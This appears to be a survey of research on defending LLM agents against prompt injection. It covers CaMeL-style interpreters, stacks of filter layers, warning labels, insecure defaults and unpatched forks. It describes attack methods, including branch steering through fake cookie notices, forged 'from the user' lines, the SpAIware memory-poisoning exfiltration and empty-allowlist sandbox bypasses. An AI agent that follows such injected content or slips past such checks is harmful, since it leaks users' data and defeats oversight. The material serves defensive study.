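½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (probability that the first fails + probability that the second fails)

For example, if one secret makes the program fail 10% of the time and the other never does, the difference is at most 5%. The theorem permits this small leak through failure, and a retry loop outside the language could repeat it. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, avoids this by developing its program on artificial data and running it on the real data only once it works.

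Garby and colleagues proved the theorem for the same interpreter that runs the agent, and the proof-checking system Lean verified every step. This removes the usual gap between a design and its code, but some assumptions remain:

- Developers must label each data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- The code that contacts the model over the network is outside the proof, which treats the model as a source of random replies.
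- All data sources are part of the program. In the tests, the bank was a simulation written in LLMbda, so someone who connects a real bank has to write and label that connection.

The language also has a command, `endorse`, that marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that `endorse` can't make secrets public, but it can let an attacker influence an action. In 1,296 attacked runs with three models, Randori failed twice. Both times the user had asked it to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36.

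Garby and colleagues describe two alternatives to isolating the planner, TypeGuard and Tacit. Both let the planner read untrusted text, so their security depends entirely on checking the planner's code with a programming language's type system. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo, and Tacit resisted all but one attack in 1,926 trials.

### CaMeL for several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the failure in their three-agent test is general. If two or more agents call each other this way and any tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, as the request about Julie did.

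Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction but sees only the names of the variables. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their labels when they pass between agents.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using five models and 949 attacks per model:

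| Protection | Attack success, average of five models | Attack success with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without protection, so the benchmark can't measure how much protection the design adds for that model. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the separate agents succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

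Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the gap involving branches that don't run. The argument for Multi-CaMeL's security holds only if the interpreter identifies every instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the dependence runs through a skipped branch, the interpreter may miss the dependence and show the instruction to the next planner. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed plans, so it doesn't inherit CaMeL's leak through retries.

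### CaMeL for screens and clicks

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They left out the data-flow policies. A policy can allow or block an email based on its recipient, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen.

The planner has to write the whole plan before any model looks at the screen, so it includes a branch for each situation it predicts. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined check answers a question such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

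On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the small open-weight model UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks without isolation. The isolated version solved 51 with one plan and 77 with three, counting a task as solved if any plan worked. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 with one plan and 62 with five. The multiple-plan figures are upper limits, because a real user would need a way to pick the plan that works. The results depended mostly on the planner, so newer models would probably do better.

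Attackers can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step that closes cookie notices, so the vision model returns the location of the fake one, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, and attacks got past both:

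- **Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code** stopped the fake notice in simple banners, where the code labelled the frame as an advertisement. It failed when the attacker used a more flexible banner format and replaced that frame.
- **Asking other models to check the vision model's answer** could not reliably separate fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate work. A second attack, which made tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels, got past this check even in a strict setting.

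The attacker can trigger only actions already in the plan, which limits the loss of protection. Cookie notices are an easy target because nearly every plan handles them and a single false answer is enough. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would need a plan that includes a transfer, and would probably need several coordinated false answers.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Since CaMeL's plan is a program, software can examine it before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, built such a check on top of CaMeL. In their example, the plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a message to it. CaMeLoT checks it in three steps:

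1. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the moves between them.
2. It marks every value from the quarantined model as untrusted, including the address.
3. A model checker, a program that searches all paths through the diagram, tests the rule that each message must have a trusted recipient. It finds a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan.

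No tool has run at this stage, so the feedback can't contain injected text or secrets from tool results, unlike the error messages in CaMeL's retry loop.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, and CaMeLoT caught all of them. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this because CaMeL checks each call separately, and they had chosen rules that such checks can't express.

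The policies that run later are still needed, because the static check could fully express only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that the agent learns only while running, such as who can read a shared file. In a test without attacks, CaMeLoT allowed nine plans that CaMeL blocked. It also blocked seven that CaMeL allowed, partly because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted.

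The check's result applies to the diagram, so it holds for the agent only if the diagram matches the plan, the tools behave as described, and the interpreter runs that same plan. CaMeLoT is a fork of CaMeL with the same core, so it presumably has the same labelling gaps at run time.

### What a proof requires of the implementation

Dongol's proofs use a different standard, called relative security, to allow for agents that are supposed to disclose some data. They compare the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys injected text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two values of the user's data apart, the attacker could also do so with the reference agent. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, but it fails if an injection makes it send a password reset code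 too.

One of the theorems concerns a simpler protection than CaMeL's. If, before the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem covers injections that each make a single tool call, at times that don't depend on the user's data. In the example with Bob, the monitor would revoke the email tool before the agent read the notes, so the document would never go out. This approach suits tasks in which the agent doesn't need to send anything after reading untrusted text.

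Dongol also modelled an agent with CaMeL-style labels and proved that it leaks information through a branch, much like the program that reveals the balance. The agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker standard that does not cover influence through branches.

The theorems apply only to software that meets seven conditions:

| Condition | What the software must ensure | How a copy could break it |
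|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written | A model carries out the plan |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read passes through the monitor | The agent also has a browser that the monitor doesn't cover |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows it | The harness loads a page and then asks for permission |
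| Silent denials | The attacker can't see that the monitor refused a request | An error message reaches the attacker |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory carries the text over |
| Trusted channels | Attackers can't write to sources that the agent trusts | A "trusted" calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

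In SpAIware, a real attack on ChatGPT, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, and every later conversation loaded it. The instruction made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages, which sent those messages to the attacker.

In Dongol's model of the attack, the monitor restores the image tool at the start of each session and does not revoke it when the agent loads its memory. Treating the memory as untrusted text fixes this, because loading it then revokes both the image tool and the tool that writes to memory. A developer who adds memory to a copied architecture must make the same change, even if the original monitor was correct for an agent without memory.

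## Stacks of prompt-injection filters and what happens when layers are removed

Building an interpreter like CaMeL's is a large job. It is much easier to keep the ordinary agent loop and add filters to it, such as markers around fetched text or a second model that looks for injected commands. A copy can easily have different filters from the original, or the same filters in a different order.

Some of these filters, or layers, change or label the text that the model reads. Others restrict the agent's tools or check each tool call before it runs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar distinction and argues that constraining an agent's behaviour gives stronger guarantees than changing its prompt.

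### Thirteen layers and 66 versions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, measured what layers contribute by removing them from whole stacks. They built 13 published defences into one agent:

| What the layer does | Layers |
|---|---|
| Labels outside text or repeats the user's task | Spotlighting, Delimiters, InstructionPrevention, SandwichPrevention |
| Filters, checks or rewrites text before the model reads it | PromptShield, PIGuard, SecInfer, Paraphrasing, FocusAgent |
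| Cleans the results that tools return | CommandSans, PromptArmor |
| Restricts which tools are available | ToolFilter |
| Checks each proposed tool call against the user's task | TaskShield |

The study tested five stacks of four layers each, along with every smaller stack left after deleting one, two or three layers. With duplicates removed and an undefended agent added, this gave 66 versions.

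All 66 used Gemini 2.5 Flash and faced the same tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Each version made 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one. Sorting the versions by the layers they contain gives these averages:

| Layers in the version | Versions | Attack success, average | Attack success, range | Utility without an attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13.3% | | 80.0% |
| Only layers that change or label text | 28 | 8.1% | 0.0–14.2% | 65.4% |
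| ToolFilter but not TaskShield | 16 | 3.5% | 0.0–7.1% | 52.2% |
| TaskShield | 21 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3% | 39.2% |

Layers that act on tools prevented more attacks than layers that act on text, but they reduced utility more. The comparison is rough because the versions also differ in their other layers. Only one layer restricts tools and only one checks calls, so the results may not apply to other layers of the same kind.

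### Taking two stacks apart

One of the stacks consists of Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans, in that order. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then utility without an attack.

| Other layers | No cleaner | PromptArmor | CommandSans | Both cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 13.3% / 80.0% | 9.2% / 72.5% | 8.8% / 72.5% | 9.6% / 70.0% |
| **Spotlighting** | 2.5% / 67.5% | 2.9% / 57.5% | 3.3% / 20.0% | 2.5% / 52.5% |
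| **TaskShield** | 0.8% / 57.5% | 0.4% / 62.5% | 0.0% / 50.0% | 0.0% / 22.5% |
| **Spotlighting and TaskShield** | 0.4% / 72.5% | 0.4% / 57.5% | 0.4% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 5.0% |

The complete stack stopped every attack but completed two of 40 tasks (5% utility). Removing CommandSans raised utility to 57.5% and let one of 240 attacks succeed (0.4%). Removing PromptArmor as well raised utility to 72.5%, again with one successful attack. From there, keeping only TaskShield resulted in 0.8% attack success and 57.5% utility, while keeping only Spotlighting resulted in 2.5% attack success and 67.5% utility.

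Attack success depended almost entirely on two of the four layers, TaskShield and Spotlighting. The success rate never exceeded 0.8% with TaskShield, stayed between 2.5% and 3.3% with Spotlighting but not TaskShield, and was at least 8.8% with neither. These two layers therefore degrade gracefully against these attacks, because a developer who drops one can roughly predict what protection remains. The two cleaners barely affected attack success as long as any other layer was present. Using both worked no better than using either one alone, as would be expected if they tend to fail on the same attacks.

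The other stack consists of Delimiters, SecInfer, ToolFilter and CommandSans:

| Other layers | Neither SecInfer nor CommandSans | SecInfer | CommandSans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 13.3% / 80.0% | 12.9% / 70.0% | 8.8% / 72.5% | 9.6% / 75.0% |
| **Delimiters** | 11.2% / 92.5% | 4.6% / 77.5% | 2.1% / 82.5% | 10.0% / 50.0% |
| **ToolFilter** | 4.2% / 52.5% | 7.1% / 65.0% | 3.3% / 52.5% | 5.0% / 45.0% |
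| **Delimiters and ToolFilter** | 0.4% / 77.5% | 2.9% / 72.5% | 3.3% / 50.0% | 5.0% / 57.5% |

Removing CommandSans and then SecInfer from the complete stack lowered attack success and raised utility at each step. The complete stack had 5.0% attack success and 57.5% utility. Without CommandSans it had 2.9% and 72.5%, and without SecInfer as well it had 0.4% and 77.5%. Removing a third layer raised attack success. ToolFilter alone had 4.2% attack success and 52.5% utility, and Delimiters alone had 11.2% and 92.5%.

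In this stack, the effect of CommandSans depended on which other defenses were present. Adding it to Delimiters cut attack success from 11.2% to 2.1%, but adding it to Delimiters and SecInfer raised attack success from 4.6% to 10.0%. Removing it from a copy could therefore weaken or strengthen the protection. ToolFilter was more consistent and lowered attack success in seven of the eight possible comparisons.

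### How one layer breaks another

Adding CommandSans to a stack of Delimiters and ToolFilter raised attack success from 0.4% to 3.3%. Delimiters puts a marker before and after each tool result to show the model which text came from outside. Chen and colleagues traced the increase to CommandSans, which ran next and sometimes deleted these markers while cleaning the result. In one travel task, only 18 of 26 results still had both markers.

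The researchers changed the code so that CommandSans cleaned only the text between the markers. Attack success fell to 0.0%, but utility rose only from 50.0% to 52.5%, far below the 77.5% of the two-layer stack. The table gives the erased-marker explanation some support, because Delimiters made almost no difference in the three stacks that combined it with CommandSans and at least one other layer. But the explanation is incomplete, since adding Delimiters to CommandSans alone cut attack success from 8.8% to 2.1%.

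A developer who copies two layers but swaps their order can also change how the agent behaves. Spotlighting inserts markers into outside text, and CommandSans skips any text shorter than eight characters. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me", which has seven. When Spotlighting ran first, its markers made the title long enough for CommandSans to process. CommandSans deleted "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly.

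Some layers remove information that a later step needs. When a user asked the agent to send a message beginning with "Congrats", the Paraphrasing layer changed the word to "Congratulations", so the task failed. In another task, TaskShield blocked a legitimate message, even with no other layer present, because the harness had not given TaskShield the membership lists that justified the choice of channel.

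Such interactions explain most of the failures in the four-layer stack that completed two of 40 tasks. The researchers compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task on smaller stacks. They attributed 30 to interactions between layers and six to a single layer, and could not explain the other two. Recording where each piece of cleaned text came from raised utility from 5.0% to 35.0%, still with no successful attacks. The code that passes information between layers is therefore part of the architecture, although a list of the layers would not include it.

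Rebuilding that code is error-prone. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to repair six two-layer stacks. Given only the source code, Codex lowered the utility of one working stack from 100% to 71.4%. With a list of rules drawn from earlier failures, it brought all six to 100% utility. Each stack was tested on at most eight tasks without an attack. No recorded attack had succeeded even before the repairs, so the experiment can't show whether the repairs made the stacks more secure.

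### Small samples and tailored attacks

Many of these differences come from only a few runs. An attack success rate of 0.4% is one successful attack in 240, and 3.3% is eight. With 40 tasks, a single task changes utility by 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers added 40 new tasks, the pair of Delimiters and ToolFilter completed 62.5% of them, compared with 77.5% of the original 40. The attack success rate against the pair stayed at 0.4%.

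Details unrelated to security can also change such results. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested seven agents on another benchmark. Reversing the order of the tool list changed the attack success rate of three of them by 6.5 to 18.8 points.

How much utility the four-layer stack lost also depended on the model. Its utility was 5.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 47.5% with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most common visible failure with Gemini was a malformed tool call, which suggests that it handled the combined changes to its input especially badly. The two-layer stack still had higher utility with both of the other models, at 62.5% and 67.5%.

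All the attack rates so far come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks tailored to three particular stacks, with 100 runs for each:

| Stack | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | The same tailored attacks with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

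The layers still reduced the number of successful attacks, but no longer to zero. The four-layer stack did no better than the two-layer stack, despite its much lower utility. In a smaller test, an automated search with at most five attempts per task found a successful attack against each of the three stacks. The researchers did not repeat the removals with tailored attacks, so the graceful degradation of TaskShield and Spotlighting is established only for attackers who don't adapt.

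### The light stack and CaMeL

Chen and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same tasks. They also counted "state-changing" runs, meaning attacked runs where the attack succeeded or the agent made any call that can change something, such as sending a message or editing a file.

| | No defence | Delimiters and ToolFilter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Utility without an attack | 80.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
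| Utility under attack | 63.8% | 75.0% | 27.1% |
| State-changing runs | 53.9% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Model usage (tokens), relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.60 | 4.86 |

The 47.9% for the light stack includes changes that the user asked for, so it is not a failure rate. The zero for CaMeL also needs caution. If the agent made no state-changing call in any attacked run, it made none of the requested changes either, and the tasks it completed must have needed only reading. The zero may reflect the older model or the setup more than CaMeL's design.

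*Kairos* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a separate comparison. CaMeL and a detector reduced attack success but completed fewer than half of the tasks when there was no attack, while prompt-level defences preserved utility but barely reduced attack success. The trade-off may be avoidable, because the Kairos system, which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and its environment, cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% and kept utility at 85.1%.

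These figures favour the light stack for everyday work, but they come from fixed attacks, which are the easiest case for it. CaMeL relies on an interpreter and policies, so a reworded attack shouldn't get past them. Delimiters relies on the model to respect its markers. ToolFilter is stricter because the model can't use a tool that isn't available, but a bill-paying task needs the payment tool, which an attacker may be able to misuse. Chen and colleagues report no tailored attacks on CaMeL, so their results can't show how much this difference matters in practice.

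### Removing a warning label from Hermes

Agents can send each other tasks over a protocol called A2A. When the open-source agent Hermes receives one, it adds a label with instructions for the model to treat the message as untrusted, ignore instructions inside it and keep secrets private. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) replaced this label with a neutral one that only named the sender. The attacker, another agent, asked Hermes to install a malicious tool.

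Han also tested two places where Hermes has no label, tools and memory, by adding one:

| Where the malicious content is | Attack success without a warning | Attack success with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| A malicious tool that is already installed | 95% | 0% |
| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs with one type of attack. Han chose the combination of attack and model that had shown the largest gap between Hermes and other agents, so the effect is probably smaller for other combinations.

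In a follow-up, *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) copied the Hermes label into OpenClaw and Claude Code. This is partial copying in reverse, with one protection moved into another architecture. Each figure below comes from 100 runs across five models.

| Agent | No label | Label naming only the A2A channel | Full Hermes label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Claude Code | 68% | 32% | 2% |

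A copy that keeps the label but shortens it to the name of the channel therefore gets about half of the benefit. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the experiments took place on different days. Without a label, OpenClaw had 35% attack success in the earlier study and 73% in this one. When Han compared the short label with no label on the same day, attack success was 77% with the short label and 83% without one in OpenClaw, and 50% and 63% in Claude Code. Both differences could be due to chance, and the test did not include the full label.

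An attacker can also write a false label. Han added a line to the attack claiming that the message came directly from the user. With the full Hermes label in place, the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse rose from 13% to 52% in Claude Code and from 34% to 52% in Hermes, but did not rise in OpenClaw. The model cannot check who wrote the Hermes label or the attacker's line, so the label makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

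The label sometimes blocked legitimate requests too. When another agent asked Claude Code to register a harmless calculator tool, the label reduced the share of successful runs from 95% to 15% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 100% to 0% with GLM-5.3, but the share stayed at 100% with MiniMax-M3. OpenClaw completed every run with all three models.

### Protection or a broken agent

An agent that can't complete tasks rarely carries out an attack. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent with both Delimiters and ToolFilter completed more tasks under attack than the undefended agent did, so its low attack success rate mostly reflects protection against those attacks. The agent with the four-layer stack had a 0.0% attack success rate but completed only 7.1% of tasks under attack, so most of its apparent security came from its failure to complete tasks.

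Bounite and Iklassov found a more extreme case. In four test runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting error. The benchmark had no category for failed runs, so it reported 0% attack success each time.

Instructional prevention, a text layer that adds a reminder to the prompt, cut attack success against an agent using Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 percentage points. In the run examined, the defence stopped 110 attacks, but in 76 of those cases the agent made no tool call and only wrote out a plan. Some of the reduction was real protection, since attack success fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among runs in which the agent still used tools.

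Delimiters cut attack success by about eight points with Qwen3.5-9B, but only because the agent used its tools less often. With Qwen3-8B, they made the agent use tools more often and raised attack success by 18 to 20.5 points. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) also reports that several defences made agents more susceptible to injection. A copy that keeps such a layer but changes the model could therefore be easier to attack than one without it.

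A guard can stop most attacks with little loss of useful work. *CT0* (2026) compared two guards on AgentDojo. A fixed list of text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. A guard built on one of the paper's own models reduced successful attacks from 16 to two, and the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks without an attack, compared with 23 before the guard was added.

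*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends also measuring utility during attacks, to distinguish a defence that blocks an attack from one that stops the agent from working. *AgentVisor* (2026) shows how much one component can affect this measure. The system checks tool calls, and a recovery step removes the injected task so that the agent can continue with the user's. During indirect injections, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks with the recovery step and 13.3% when the system only blocked suspicious requests.

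## Defaults, patches and platform protections that copies leave behind

A developer can copy every sandbox, permission check and filter described so far and still end up with a less safe agent. A protection may be off until the user turns it on. The original's maintainers may fix a flaw a week after the developer copied the code. Some of the protection may also come from the platform the original runs on, such as Docker.

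### How many protections are off by default

The benchmark of six coding agents by Zhu and colleagues grew out of a larger survey, which checked 40 coding agents (27 open-source and 13 closed-source) for the same ten mechanisms. Their runtime tests cover nine of these. The tenth is audit logging, which records what the agent did.

This gives 400 combinations of agent and mechanism. Three language models and two researchers rated each one independently, using source code where they had it, official documentation and command-line help. They chose among five ratings:

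- **Always on:** no public setting turns the mechanism off.
- **On by default:** the user can turn it off with one setting.
- **Opt-in:** the agent has the mechanism, but the user has to turn it on.
- **Absent:** the evidence shows that the agent doesn't have it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence is missing or contradictory.

A rating needed three of the five votes. In 18 cases no rating received three votes, and the two researchers settled those with a third colleague. The final ratings were 205 confirmed implementations, 83 confirmed absences and 112 unknowns.

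| Mechanism | Confirmed implementations | On without user action | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Read-only mode | 31 | 1 | 30 |
| Permissions for external tools | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Audit logging | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| The other six | 93 | 49 | 44 |
| **All ten** | **205** | **96** | **109** |

Just over half of the confirmed implementations are therefore opt-in, but this figure makes the agents look slightly worse than they are. Automatic approval removes a protection, so "opt-in" is the safer default for it. Leaving read-only mode off by default also makes sense, because a coding agent that started in it couldn't write code. Without these two mechanisms, 53 of the remaining 144 implementations (37%) are opt-in.

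The "other six" row covers network isolation, command allowlists, command denylists, path restriction, project trust and prompt-injection filters. Nearly half of the implementations of these mechanisms are off by default. A copy can therefore include all the code for network isolation and still allow every connection.

Engineers call a product "secure by default" if its protections work without any action by the user. A developer who forks an agent copies its defaults along with its code, but one who rewrites it from a list of features has to choose the defaults again, and the list may not mention them. Testing can also hide a difference in defaults if the testers change the settings first, as Pirch and colleagues did when they switched on Nanobot's sandbox.

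Unknown ratings are more common for closed-source agents (69 of 130, or 53%) than for open-source ones (43 of 270, or 16%). All 13 closed-source ratings for prompt-injection filters are unknown. Customers may have no way to find out what a closed edition kept from an open original.

The known ratings are fairly reliable. Agreement was 0.91 between the two researchers and 0.74 among all five raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the researchers' score covers only the 192 combinations where neither chose "unknown". The ratings also don't measure how well a mechanism works. Gemini CLI's path restriction is always on, yet 38 of 40 attack checks succeeded against it in the runtime tests.

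### Gemini CLI and its fork

The survey includes Gemini CLI, which Google released in June 2025, and its fork Qwen Code, which Alibaba's Qwen team released a month later. The table shows the rating most of the five raters gave.

| Mechanism | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Path restriction | Always on | Opt-in |
| Project trust | On by default | Opt-in |
| Audit logging | Always on | On by default |
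| Prompt-injection filter | Always on | Unknown |
| Permissions for external tools | Opt-in | On by default |
| Command denylist | No majority | Opt-in |
| Automatic approval, network isolation, command allowlist, read-only mode | Opt-in | Opt-in |

Qwen Code has looser defaults for path restriction, project trust and logging, and a stricter default for external tools. The difference in project trust probably matters most. In the runtime tests, turning on project trust in Qwen Code lowered the attack success rate from 80% to 52%, but users have to turn it on themselves.

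The ratings describe both products as of August 2026, so they don't show how the differences arose. Qwen Code's developers may have relaxed defaults they inherited, or Gemini CLI's developers may have tightened theirs after the split in a change the fork never adopted. Some of the differences may also come from the raters, since two of the five rated Gemini CLI's project trust as unknown.

### When an empty list lets everyone in

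An empty allowlist should refuse everything. In several agents, it has done the opposite.

Nanobot's list of people who may send it messages is empty by default. According to Nanobot's security guide, an empty list used to allow all users, so anyone who could find the agent on a messaging platform could give it instructions unless the owner had added a name. In newer versions an empty list refuses everyone, and an owner who wants a public agent has to enter an asterisk.

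The change came in early March 2026, but Nanobot's documentation is inconsistent about the version. The security guide places it after version 0.1.4.post3, while the changelog places it in that version. The release notes for 0.1.4.post4 mention a repaired authorisation bypass and stricter handling of this list, which supports the later version. HKUDS's *nanobot*, the project's main page, dates the post4 release to March 8. Anyone still running post3 can check how it behaves by sending it a message from an unlisted account.

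This kind of flaw is easy to write. In Python, an empty list counts as false, so the following check refuses nobody if the list is empty:

```
if allowed and sender not in allowed:
    refuse()
```

The check works for any list with at least one name, so a test that adds a name and then writes from another account would pass.

The same flaw affected control of outbound connections in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a tool that limits any program's file and network access without using a container. A post titled *allowedDomains* reports that the tool's documentation said an empty list of permitted domains meant no network access. But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy listed no domains. A sandboxed program could then connect to outside addresses.

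Claude Code had the flaw too. The post describes setting an empty list to isolate Claude Code completely, then finding that it could reach any server on the internet. A user who permitted a single domain therefore had more protection than one who permitted none. In the earlier formulas, N was false for exactly the users who had asked for its strictest version.

OpenClaw has had two variants of this problem. In versions before 2026.2.22, an empty sender list in the optional BlueBubbles plugin, which connects the agent to Apple's iMessage, disabled the sender checks and let strangers message the agent, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22 BlueBubbles*. The plugin for Tlon, another messaging service, treated a list that the owner had deliberately emptied as if the owner had never set one. GitLab's *GHSA-pw7h-9g6p-c378* (2026) warns that this could silently undo a decision to block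 everyone.

In all these cases, the code treats an empty list the same as a missing one. Mezmo (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, describes the consequences in its notes on a change to its own agent. Until July 2026, both an empty filter and a missing filter gave the agent every external tool. An operator who deleted entries one at a time would narrow the agent's access until the last deletion, which restored access to every external tool. Operators also had no direct way to request an agent without tools, so they entered a made-up name that matched nothing.

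In Mezmo, an empty filter now grants no tools, but a missing filter still grants all of them. This keeps existing settings files working but isn't secure by default.

Copying a settings file can bring the flaw back even if nobody copies the faulty code. An empty sender allowlist blocks every sender in a current Nanobot but allows every sender in a fork from before the change. A developer can check any copy by testing each allowlist with the setting missing, an empty list and one entry.

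### How far forks fall behind

Anthropic's repair also shows why fork maintainers can miss a fix. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that the update came out on November 26, 2025. According to *allowedDomains*, the Claude Code changelog entry read "Fix proxy DNS resolution" and didn't mention security. The public vulnerability entry appeared eight days later and named only sandbox-runtime, with a severity of 1.8 out of 10. A maintainer who follows changelogs or ports only severe fixes would probably have skipped it.

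Two studies measured how often forks lack such fixes. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 popular GitHub projects and their 5.8 million forks. Most of those forks are temporary or inactive, so the study kept only the 3,820 with at least ten stars, at least 100 commits (recorded changes) of their own and some activity in the past year.

They then traced 33,767 commits from creation, through acceptance into the original project, to the last fork that adopted them. The median commit took 3.2 days, but the slowest tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull the change accounted for 73% of the total delay, far more than writing or reviewing it.

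Frequent updates don't guarantee a short delay. In 414 forks, maintainers had pulled from the original more than 1,000 times, yet the average delay was over ten days. The researchers suggest that maintainers update in bursts or take only some of the changes.

These delays also make forks look more secure than they are, because they cover only changes that a fork eventually adopted. To look for missing fixes, the researchers reviewed 153 cases in which one project in a family of forks had a security-related change that another seemed to need. They judged that the second project probably still had the flaw in 83 of these cases, and they wrote working demonstrations for 35.

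Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched for unpatched flaws on a larger scale. Public vulnerability databases usually examine only the project named in a report, so they don't recognise the commits that exist only in its forks. The researchers solved this with Software Heritage, an archive that links more than five billion commits from different hosting sites:

1. For each known flaw, they looked up the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it.
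2. They followed every later commit that builds on the one that introduced the flaw, in any project.
3. They marked a commit as patched if it was the fix, or if it built directly on a patched commit.
4. They treated any fork with an unpatched latest commit as possibly vulnerable.

PANDA, a program-analysis tool, began as a fork of the emulator QEMU. Its developers have worked separately for more than a decade and have rarely taken changes from QEMU. PANDA's history includes the commit that introduced a severe flaw from 2019 but not QEMU's fix.

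The search found 2.2 million potentially affected forks. The researchers then checked 195 cases by hand, each pairing a severe flaw with a fork that had a significant number of users. They confirmed 135, nine of which the fork maintainers also confirmed. The other 60 were false alarms, so 2.2 million is an upper estimate. It also includes forks that nobody uses.

A maintainer may also stop working on a fork without telling its users. *Mind the Gap* describes a 2025 flaw in a family of Rust libraries for unpacking archive files. The flaw could let an attacker run code. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, no longer had an active maintainer and would not get a fix, so its users had to switch to a different fork.

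### The pace of OpenClaw's fixes

Neither study is specifically about agents. A fork of OpenClaw has an unusually large number of fixes to keep up with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected all 602 security advisories the project published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, an average of 5.7 a day. At that rate, a fork one week behind lacks the fixes for about 40 advisories, although some will concern plugins or platforms that the fork doesn't include.

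The researchers also tried to find the commit that fixed each flaw by matching the advisories with the OSV vulnerability database. They could not find the commit for 130 of the 602. A fork maintainer who used the same method would know that these flaws exist but would have to search the code for the fixes or take a whole new release of OpenClaw.

Developers who rewrite an agent in another language cannot directly apply a commit that fixes a known flaw in the original. They have to read each advisory, decide whether their own code makes the same mistake, and write a new fix. Vulnerability databases would not list their project as affected unless someone reported the flaw separately. A rewrite with no published vulnerabilities may have had fewer people looking for them.

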